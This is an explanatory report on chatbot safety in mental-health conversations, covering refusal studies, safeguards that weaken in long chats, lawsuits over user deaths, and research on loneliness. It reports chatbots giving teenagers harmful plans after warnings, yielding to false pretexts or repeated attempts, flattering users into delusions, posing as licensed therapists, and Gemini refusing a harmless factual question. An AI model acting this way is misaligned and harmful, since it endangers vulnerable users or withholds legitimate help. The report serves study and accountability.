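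Gemini's odds of giving a direct answer were about a tenth of ChatGPT's (an adjusted odds ratio of 0.09), while Claude's were about double ChatGPT's (2.01), HealthDay reported. Counting only refusals therefore makes Gemini look safest, but it also declined to say which US state has the highest suicide rate, which a student might need for an essay. The team ran the study in October 2024 on GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to 404 Media, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

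McBain's team asked each question on its own, but in real use the warning sign may be in another message. A user might describe despair on Monday and ask a plain factual question in a new chat on Thursday. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries" meant to catch this. A separate model writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs, and ChatGPT uses them for a limited time if a serious concern arises.

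OpenAI reported that its updates improved safe responses by 50% in long single conversations involving suicide or self-harm. Across separate conversations, the improvement was 39% for GPT-5.5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. These figures are hard to interpret because OpenAI didn't give the rate of safe responses before the updates. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60%, which would leave many failures, or from 60% to 90%.

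Tests by others suggest that the problem has lessened but persists. At the company Mpathic, psychologists hold long conversations with chatbots, using clinician-written scenarios that include both explicit and subtle signs of risk. The chatbots still struggled with the subtle signs, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Mello-Klein's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* reports that chatbots have become better at responding to suicidal thoughts but still do badly with most other conditions.

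To check whether a model missed a risk, an investigator can replace the hint of the risk with a plain statement of it and resend the conversation. If the model now refuses, it had learned the rule but failed to detect from the hint that the rule applied.

### Giving way under pressure

Sometimes the model clearly did detect the danger, because it refused or gave a warning before it helped. The Associated Press looked at more than three hours of chats between ChatGPT and researchers posing as vulnerable teenagers, and found that ChatGPT typically warned against the risky activity and then supplied detailed, personalised plans (PBS News, *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, 2025).

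Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, registered three ChatGPT accounts as 13-year-olds and sent 20 prepared prompts from each, on self-harm, eating disorders or substance abuse. When ChatGPT refused, they could get a harmful answer by giving a short, false reason for asking, according to the group's *Fake Friend* (2025).

The group also sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times to GPT-4o, the model behind those chats, through OpenAI's programming interface. Researchers labelled 638 of the 1,200 replies (53%) as harmful, and 297 of those offered a follow-up, sometimes encouraging the user to go further. The 53% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT harms teenagers, because the group chose prompts that a chatbot should handle with care and sent them through an interface where no account was registered to a child. The 1,200 replies also cover only 60 different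 prompts. The result does show that anyone could get such answers from GPT-4o without technical skill.

Later tests of GPT-5 seem to conflict. Futurism reported that in an October 2025 retest by the same group, 63 of 120 GPT-5 replies were harmful, compared with 52 of 120 from GPT-4o. With samples this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect improvements made early that month. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o, and that an update had raised the share of suicide-related replies meeting the company's standards from 77% to 91%.

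OpenAI may also count as safe some partial answers that a campaign group would label harmful. It trained GPT-5 on safe completions, which can mean giving a partial answer where an older model would have refused. GPT-5 answered several requests about self-harm and eating disorders that GPT-4o refused. However, some of the GPT-5 replies Futurism describes, including tips for hiding an eating disorder, are hard to defend as safe.

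Repeated requests can succeed even if pressure has no effect on the model. Suppose a model wrongly complies with 5% of identical requests. Someone who sends the request in ten fresh chats has about a 40% chance of getting at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.95¹⁰). To rule this out, an investigator should send the original request many times without the appeal. If it rarely works alone but often works after the appeal, the appeal is changing the model's response. If the rates are similar, the refusal was unreliable from the start, and the user succeeded by trying more times.

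### Safeguards that weaken in long chats

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. That month, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI added that its filters had missed some content because they rated it as less serious than it was. It did not say how long a chat had to be before the risk rose, or how much the risk rose.

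Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, measured one part of this. They took 400 statements, some expressing suicidal thoughts and some not, and inserted them up to 200 turns into transcripts of five psychotherapy conversations and three synthetic ones. Then 49 models and 8 clinicians judged whether each statement expressed suicidal thoughts. The score was F1, which combines two measures:

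F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged statements that really were suicidal, and recall is the share of suicidal statements that the reader flagged. A perfect reader scores 1 on both.

Scores fell in every family of models as conversations got longer. Larger and newer models did better but still declined, whereas the clinicians averaged 0.86 both at the start and after 200 turns. Even so, eight of the nine proprietary models scored higher than the clinicians at 200 turns.

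The researchers then tested twelve of the best models in conversations of up to 1,500 turns. The decline depended on the conversation's content as well as its length, and was steepest in conversations built to mislead the model. Repeating the instructions recovered a median of 89% of the loss in therapy conversations, but only 38% in those built to mislead. A business can try this cheaply by having its software repeat the key safety instructions at intervals. However, the study tested only recognition, and a model that spots a suicidal statement when asked to classify it might still respond badly in a chat.

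Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots' replies in *The Slow Drift of Support*. They had GPT-5.2 play 50 fictional patients, who talked to DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3 for up to 20 turns. The patient either followed a script that slowly became more demanding or adapted to each reply and pressed on any sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 also judged the replies, and each conversation ended at the first "breach" of a preset limit.

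| | Scripted patient | Adaptive patient |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a breach | 87.3% | 88% |
| Average turn of first breach | 9.21 | 4.64 |

About half of the breaches were promises of certainty, such as telling a patient that he would definitely be fine. Others involved taking on a professional's role or presenting the chatbot as the user's main support. Few involved approval of self-harm, so the 87% breach rate is not the rate at which these models help with dangerous requests. False certainty can still do harm, because someone with panic disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder may feel better briefly and then need reassurance more often.

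The experiment also cannot separate the effect of length from that of pressure, because the scripted patient asked for more as the chat went on. The adaptive patient got a breach in about half as many turns, which suggests that pressure was a large part of the cause. Together with Kalinich's results, this makes a simple limit on chat length look like a weak remedy, since a distressed user can push hard in the first five messages.

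To test whether a long conversation's length or its content caused the failure, an investigator can replace the earlier turns with neutral ones and repeat the final request. If the chatbot still fails to refuse after 100 neutral turns, length alone is enough to cause the failure. If it fails only after the original 100 turns, something in them contributed. The investigator can also check whether the system had cut from the chatbot's context an early message in which the user disclosed a risk.

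Some harmful chats contain no request that the chatbot should have refused. The viewpoint article *It is the journey not the destination* argues that a user can get worse through lost sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from other people while every reply looks acceptable. Reviewers who score replies one at a time would miss this.

### Roles and training to please

A companion chatbot has to stay in character and follow its safety rules, and the two can conflict. Of the two companion bots in Clark's test, Nomi endorsed five of the six bad ideas and Replika endorsed three, and both missed the euphemism for suicide. Both bots, and two role-playing bots on Character.AI, asked users to confirm they were adults, then readily kept talking to users who gave much younger ages. Three of these four bots also presented themselves as licensed therapists.

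A role does not always have this effect. One of the Character.AI therapists endorsed only one idea, the same number as ChatGPT and Gemini, while a purpose-built therapy app endorsed three. Clark's comparison included only two to four bots of each kind, so it suggests that companions are worse but does not establish it.

Training a chatbot to please users can produce the same failure even when it isn't playing a character. Several bots in the test raised concerns but dropped them when pressed, and one explained, "I'm here to listen and support you no matter what." A good therapist can support a patient and still oppose some of their plans. Clark also praised the bots for being supportive during the chats, which may have encouraged them to agree. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had withdrawn an overly flattering version of GPT-4o. It later admitted that the model had sometimes failed to recognise signs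 of delusion or emotional dependency.

Two changes to the input help identify these causes. If the model refuses the same request under a neutral system prompt, the role it was given probably caused the failure. If it endorses a plan presented as the user's own but criticises the same plan presented as a stranger's, the likely cause is sycophancy.

In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI tested what happens when the assigned role is itself harmful. Its researchers instructed models to persuade a simulated user of claims on topics ranging from harmless opinions to terrorism and child abuse, and a separate model judged whether each one tried. Leading models refuse almost every direct request for help with serious crimes, but in August 2025 even the model that attempted persuasion least often did so in about a quarter of the clearly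 harmful cases.

The February 2026 retest, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), found a wide gap between companies. On the clearly harmful topics, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion less than 10% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, and still complied with 75% when the researchers used a plainer instruction. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had complied with 35%. The test measured whether a model tried to persuade, not whether it would have succeeded with a real person. All the models received the same requests, so the requests cannot explain the gap. Two companies had shown that near-total refusal was achievable, so Gemini's result looks like a failure of training or testing.

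More reasoning before the reply helped Gemini 3 Pro, whose failure rate fell from about 90% on its low reasoning setting to about 25% on the high one. The GPT and Claude models stayed near zero on both. In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. The Gemini result suggests that this can help a model with weak refusals, but a failure rate of about 25% is far too high for reasoning to be a safeguard by itself.

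Newer models have since replaced all three, so the ranking may no longer hold. The rate rose and fell sharply between successive Gemini Pro releases over about a year, so a business that switches to a newer model should rerun its refusal tests, even if the old model passed them.

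## Weighing the lawsuits over harm to users

The lawsuits concern real people who died or fell ill, whereas most of the tests described so far relied on invented users. The plaintiffs' lawyers can also quote what the chatbot wrote to these people. By December 2026 a San Francisco court was handling 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Families had also sued Google and Character.AI, and nine US states had sued OpenAI. None of the cases below has reached a verdict.

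### What a complaint is worth as evidence

A lawsuit starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff's lawyers give their version of events and name the laws they think the defendant broke. They write it to win, so they may pick a few dozen messages out of thousands and have little reason to include the ones that help the company. At that point nobody has cross-examined a witness or compared the quotations with the full log.

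An accurate quotation is good evidence of what the chatbot wrote, and a single reply can show that a safeguard failed once. But a quotation is much weaker evidence about the rest of the conversation, such as how often the chatbot suggested a crisis line, and weaker still about why someone died.

A judge's refusal to dismiss a suit doesn't confirm the facts either. When a company asks for dismissal, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether the law could then offer a remedy.

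Lawsuits also cannot show how common such harm is. In filings in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers said ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users in August 2025. Worldwide, roughly 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 63,000 of those users would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Someone's use of ChatGPT before dying is therefore weak evidence of harm, and the content of the chats matters more. But many bereaved families never see the chats, and many who do will not sue. The true number of people harmed could be far above 33 or below it.

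### Four cases about teenagers

| Case | User | Product | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Boy, 14, died | Character.AI | Reportedly settled |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Boy, 16, died | ChatGPT | Pending in San Francisco |
| Habib v. OpenAI | Boy, 15, died | ChatGPT | Pending in San Francisco |
| Emma v. Google | Girl, 13, survived | Gemini, inside Google search | Pending in Santa Clara County |

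In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI over the death of her son Sewell. He had been talking to a character based on *Game of Thrones* and, she alleges, had fallen in love with it. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) described sexual roleplay and chatbots that posed as a romantic partner and as a therapist. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman, a critic of the suit, writes that Sewell "arguably interpreted" the character's replies as encouragement to die.

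A line that a chatbot writes in character can be ambiguous, so Garcia's lawyers would have had to show how a 14-year-old understood it. The sexual content is easier to prove. If the chat log contains it, the app produced it for a child, and proving that doesn't require showing what led to his death.

According to slides from George Mason University (2026), Character.AI responded that the suit attacked protected speech, that product liability law does not cover a service, and that Garcia had identified no legal duty the company owed. Other families made claims similar to Garcia's. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* counted six suits. In three of them, families of girls aged 12 to 14 alleged sexually abusive content and a design that fostered dependence.

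**Raine.** Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about how to end his life and "pulled Adam deeper into a dark and hopeless place", whereas a trusted person might have sent him to a professional (Los Angeles Times, 2025). They also argue that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, because it already blocked users who sought copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

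On the day Adam's parents sued, OpenAI publicly admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long chats. This makes the parents' account more believable, but OpenAI was describing ChatGPT in general, and the only way to tell whether the safeguards weakened in Adam's chats is to read his log. In its court answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that his parents had quoted selected parts of the chats. The two sides could both be right about the log, since ChatGPT could have repeatedly directed Adam to seek help and also given him dangerous information.

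**Habib.** Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, and its partners filed several suits against OpenAI in October 2026. One concerns Mathias Habib, a Lebanese boy who had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. According to Focal News, his family alleges that after he mentioned a book about the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and introduced bleak ideas about life.

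In late March 2026 Mathias began to express suicidal thoughts. The family alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services, and that it romanticised death. They say that on 22 April it helped him prepare posts he had said would appear after he died.

This last allegation is the strongest if the log supports it, because ChatGPT would no longer have had to infer his intention from a subtle hint. ChatGPT's failure to end the conversation is weaker evidence of a fault, since cutting off a suicidal teenager can leave him alone with the problem. A better test is whether ChatGPT urged him to contact someone who could help.

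The claim that ChatGPT changed his view of life is harder to prove. His lawyers say it led him into philosophy "unprompted", but in Focal News's account, the change came after he mentioned a book. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026), his father said that "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. That count covers the interactions as a whole, so it is unclear how many of the mentions were the chatbot's.

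This case is more relevant to current products than the many earlier suits that concern GPT-4o, because Mathias had these conversations in 2026, after OpenAI published its rules for users aged 13 to 17. If ChatGPT was treating him as a teenager, his log will be evidence of how well those rules worked.

Two other suits filed that week, by Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege months of manipulation that ended in psychosis. Hill had wanted to communicate with a dead loved one, and Works had wanted a reliable source of information. Their lawyers say both are recovering.

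The parents of a 13-year-old in North Carolina, whose lawyers call her Emma, sued Google in November 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026) reports that her school had blocked ChatGPT and the Gemini app on its laptops, but not Google search, which includes a Gemini-powered chat feature called AI Mode. Blocking a chatbot by name can therefore leave the same technology available through another product.

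Emma's lawyers allege that Gemini told her she had several severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and funeral, and coached her to hide her distress from her family. According to EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), by March 2026 she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it and had asked it how to stop. Monitoring software flagged a document titled "Funeral". Her mother logged into the account and saw her writing a farewell letter, and her father intervened.

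Google said it was reviewing the claims and that AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm and against attempts to bypass those protections. One of the family's lawyers replied that Emma could keep going back "over and over". If both statements are accurate, Gemini refused some requests but answered when she tried again, the kind of unreliable refusal described in the previous section.

The lawyers also say that Google gives ordinary users full transcripts of their chats but withholds them for student accounts. If so, schools and parents cannot easily check either side's claims without a court order.

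### Cases about adults

Most of the leading cases involve teenagers, but many of the early suits involve adults. In November 2025, lawyers filed seven suits against OpenAI, six on behalf of adults and one on behalf of a 17-year-old; four of the seven users had died by suicide (Fortune (2025)).

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Her heirs allege that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). His own estate has sued OpenAI separately, alleging that ChatGPT validated his belief that his mother was spying on him (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

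The allegation is mainly about sycophancy, not a failure to refuse. A man who says his mother is spying on him is not making a dangerous request, so a filter for forbidden requests would probably not flag him. A candid assistant would have told him it saw no evidence for the belief. Adams was also not the user, so a warning on Soelberg's screen would not have reached her.

In June 2026 a mother sued OpenAI over the suicide of her 24-year-old daughter. She alleges that GPT-4o reinforced her daughter's suicidal thoughts and discouraged her from seeking outside help, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI sued over chatbot's alleged role in young woman's suicide* (2026). An age check would not have protected the daughter, who was an adult. If the allegations are true, the fault lies in how the chatbot treated a user in crisis.

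### The suits by state governments

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. The eight used the same outside lawyers, and their complaints share long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight lawsuits are therefore more like one set of allegations filed in several courts than separate investigations that reached the same conclusions.

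The states' main allegation is that OpenAI deceived the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe when they were not. They cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI gave its app. They also say that OpenAI never kept a pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research, and that users can easily get round its safeguards.

The states describe sycophancy and emotional language as ways to manipulate users, keep them talking and make them dependent. As Stanciuc (2026) explains the allegation in *'OpenAI is hurting kids'*, ChatGPT earns trust by being agreeable and imitating compassion, then reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice or coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and at times discourages them from sharing it with parents, friends or the authorities.

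A state suing under a consumer protection law has an advantage over the families because it usually doesn't have to prove that the product caused a particular death. It has to show that the company made misleading claims, and OpenAI's claims are public. But "safe" is vague, and a company can argue that it is a general description nobody would take as a guarantee. Chat logs alone wouldn't prove that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable in order to build dependence, because training on users' ratings can produce flattery that nobody planned. Internal documents about why OpenAI chose or kept that behaviour would be much better evidence.

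The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. They also accuse OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, and several complaints cover matters that have little to do with tone, such as children's data and AI agents that broke into computer systems. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that ChatGPT has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack. That may be true, but it doesn't address the charge that earlier statements about safety were misleading.

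### Whether a chatbot is a product, a service or speech

A company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful, but it is usually liable for a service only if it was careless. OpenAI has argued in court filings that ChatGPT is a service, according to Focal News, while the families say that its design choices are product defects. If OpenAI wins this point, the families can still sue for negligence, but they will have to prove that the company was careless.

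The most detailed ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from May 2025. Judge Anne Conway let the case continue and dismissed only one claim, as Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reported. She treated Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Her examples of possible defects included the lack of age checks and of ways to report a problem.

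Her distinction is hard to apply to tone. A missing age check is clearly a feature of the app and a particular sentence is clearly expression, but sycophancy is somewhere in between, because developers produce it through training and users encounter it only in the chatbot's words. The lawyers in the ChatGPT cases describe it as design. Their petition lists heightened sycophancy and humanlike mannerisms alongside a memory that stores intimate details, pressure to keep chatting, and constant availability.

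Goldman thinks the distinction is illusory, because nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what it expresses. This objection is strong for warmth and flattery but weaker for an age check or a system that ends a chat, because a court can describe those features without judging any idea.

The First Amendment to the US constitution protects both speech and the right to receive it. Judge Conway let Character.AI rely on its users' right to receive speech, but said she was not prepared "at this stage" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Goldman finds this plainly wrong because, in his view, speech is words strung together. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticises the ruling, and the free-speech group FIRE calls her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

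The critics are probably right that the output counts as speech in the ordinary sense, but that would not settle the case, because courts already hold people liable for some speech, such as fraud and defamation. It is harder to decide how far the law may require a company to change the way its chatbot talks. Goldman cites another case, in which an Illinois court rejected claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive, partly because "addictive" seemed to be another word for engaging. A chatbot company could make the same argument about a warm personality.

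### What counts as causing a suicide

Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one party responsible for another person's suicide, because they treated it as that person's own act. In the Raine case, the question will be whether OpenAI's alleged failures were a "substantial factor" in the death, according to BAM Law's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death and Product Liability Claims Over Teen’s ChatGPT Use*. The chatbot must have made a real contribution to the death, but it doesn't have to be the only cause.

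Several families say their child had no history of mental illness. Mathias Habib's lawyers also say a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. This makes some other explanations less likely, but teenagers often hide distress, so the lack of another known cause does not prove that ChatGPT was the cause.

Emma's heavy use of Gemini and her crisis both began in December 2025, but that timing doesn't show which led to the other. The chats may have made her ill, or she may have become unhappy for another reason and then turned to Gemini. Both could be true, with each making the other worse. Her lawyers would have a stronger argument if the log showed ordinary questions at first, then a diagnosis that Gemini introduced, and only then signs of despair.

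Some kinds of conduct are easier to connect to a death than others. If a user was about to confide in a parent and the chatbot talked him out of it, the chatbot removed a specific chance of rescue. Practical help from the chatbot shortly before a death is also fairly direct evidence. Months of gloomy or flattering conversation may do just as much harm, but their effect is much harder to separate from everything else in a person's life.

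### What the company had to know

How much a plaintiff must prove the company knew depends on the claim. For negligence, it is generally enough that the company should have foreseen the danger. Judge Conway accepted that releasing Character.AI to the public had created a foreseeable risk. OpenAI will find it harder to deny that it should have foreseen any harm that happened after its August 2025 admission about long chats.

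Some claims require actual knowledge. Garcia accused Google of helping Character.AI distribute a defective product, since the technology had begun at Google. She pointed to Google's 2021 decision not to launch an earlier version, after employees warned that people might read too much meaning into its words. The judge found this enough for the case to continue. Goldman objects that Google or Character.AI may have fixed the problem afterwards, a possibility the judge could not consider at that stage.

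The newer suits make similar allegations. The families who sued in November 2025 claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Emma's parents claim that Google's leaders knew Gemini 3 Flash was dangerous. They cite the research group KORA, which gave the model failing marks on many measures of how it handles young people's mental health. KORA's results are evidence about the model, but they don't show what executives knew when they released it. To show that, the family will need emails, internal test results or testimony.

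When a user attacks someone else, the issue is whether the company should have warned others. Families of victims of a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that it had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The flag makes that defence harder to use in the Tumbler Ridge cases, though how much harder depends on what the flagged messages contained and how many harmless accounts the same system flags.

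### Rulings and settlements so far

The Garcia ruling was never appealed, and the case never went to trial. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle several suits by families of teenagers. Midwestern Citizen, in *When Chatbots Talk*, reports that Garcia's was among them, along with cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. A settlement compensates a family without deciding who was right. No jury will weigh Sewell's full log, and judges elsewhere remain free to disagree with Judge Conway.

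In February 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that twelve ChatGPT cases be coordinated, including Raine and the suit by Adams's estate. OpenAI supported this, while the Raines and Adams's estate opposed it. The order paused the cases until a coordinating judge took over. In August that judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

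Other rulings have mostly been about where a case should proceed. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause the suit by Soelberg's estate while the state cases continued (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). In September another federal judge sent Florida's suit back to state court (Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026)). Neither judge decided whether ChatGPT had harmed anyone.

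The plaintiffs' lawyers told the San Francisco court in July that they expected at least 50 suits there. Swift (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years.

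## What studies show about effects on users

A lawsuit can document what happened to one person, but not how chatbots affect users in general. Surveys can show how many people use chatbots and how those people differ from others. To find out whether the chatbot causes the difference, researchers usually need an experiment that randomly assigns people to different chatbots or to none.

### How many young people use chatbots

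In October 2026 Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that advises families on media, published a nationally representative survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, but 36% of 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds had used one, as had 73% of 13-year-olds, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). Nearly half of teenagers and about a quarter of 9- to 12-year-olds used AI at least weekly. In both groups, those who had used it the day before had spent about an hour on it.

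Only 11% of the teenage users said they enjoyed AI "a lot", and 4% of the young people surveyed named ChatGPT as the one platform they couldn't live without. This suggests that most treat AI as a tool, though a small group could still be very attached to it.

Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look things up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Most companion users must therefore have had one too, because even if the other 7% had all used AI as a companion, they would make up only about one in five companion users.

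Estimates of companion use depend heavily on what a survey asks. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports a survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, in which more than a third of adolescents and young adults had an AI companion. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which roughly three-quarters of US teenagers had used one. Trying a companion once is very different from having one, and surveys also differ in whether they count ChatGPT as a companion.

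### Loneliness and companion use

In Gallup's survey, people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who didn't. Lonely people may turn to chatbots, or chatbots may take up time that people would otherwise spend with friends. Something else could also cause both loneliness and chatbot use. For example, Gallup found that young people without a trusted adult outside the family were more likely to have no friendships, online or offline. Such a person might be lonely and also have only a chatbot to ask for advice. Gallup warned that its findings can't separate these explanations.

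Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with few social contacts who seek emotional support from AI companions. The companions may have lowered their wellbeing, or they may have sought support because they were already struggling.

Surveying the same people over months shows which change came first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over a year. People who felt more emotionally isolated later used chatbots more for company, and people who increased that use felt more isolated four months later. However, the second result relies on a single survey question. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did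 not predict feeling more disconnected. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

Zhang and colleagues followed users of Character.AI, surveying 1,182 people at the start and 439 of them about a year later. Heavier use at the start predicted heavier use at follow-up, and heavier users at follow-up spent less time with other people in person and had lower wellbeing. The researchers estimated the size of this indirect link by multiplying its two steps. A difference of one standard deviation in how intensely people used the chatbot went with 0.17 standard deviations less in-person contact, and each standard deviation of contact went with about 0.14 more wellbeing:

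−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

The link is therefore very small for the average user, and it is a correlation. The researchers measured chatbot use, in-person contact and wellbeing at the same follow-up, so people could have seen less of their friends first and then filled the time with Character.AI. Also, 63% of the original participants did not complete the second survey, so those who did may not be typical.

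### The randomised trials

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 adults, whose mean age was about 40. The researchers came from MIT and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and so had a stake in the result. Participants had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of nine combinations of format (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or anything they liked).

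The table shows some of the differences at the end of the trial, adjusted for people's earlier scores. Loneliness is scored from 1 to 4 and emotional dependence from 1 to 5. "Problematic use" means compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
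| Personal topics instead of free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

These figures appear to be points on the scales, and if so, the randomised differences are tiny. They are also hard to attribute to manner alone, because the instructions for the two voices changed what the chatbot said as well as how it sounded. The chatbot ignored users' boundaries in about 14% of its messages in the engaging voice, compared with 3% in text. People given a voice also chatted for longer, but the statistical model holds daily usage time constant, so these figures may leave out part of the voice's effect.

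The bottom row is the weakest evidence in the table, though it is probably the one newspapers would quote. Participants chose whether to chat beyond the required five minutes, and those who chatted much longer may have done so because they were lonely. Fang and colleagues also had no group without a chatbot, so they can't tell whether the small overall fall in loneliness during the trial came from ChatGPT or from something else, such as the holidays.

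Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how a chatbot's manner affects users in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activity of an open-weight model to create versions ranging from warm and sociable to cold and formal. Each of 2,028 UK adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

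The warmer versions made people feel slightly better straight after a chat. They also made people sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. After a month, they had made no detectable difference to emotional health. The estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), which rules out all but a very small average effect in either direction.

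Averages can hide harm to a minority, so Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. This pattern is seen in addiction and may be an early sign of dependence, but it is not a diagnosis. The researchers estimated that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person would show the pattern.

In 2026 researchers at the University of British Columbia compared a chatbot with human company, which neither of the other two trials did. They studied 296 first-semester students, who may be the closest group in these trials to teenagers. For two weeks each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive bot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*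 (2026). 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that their loneliness fell by around 9%.

The chatbot Sam wrote more empathetic messages than the human partners did, so a lack of warmth can't explain why it did worse. The researchers suspect that people also need to give support, and students were more likely to return kindness to a person than to the bot. Still, Sam reduced negative mood more than journaling did, and there was no sign in the trial that Sam made anyone lonelier.

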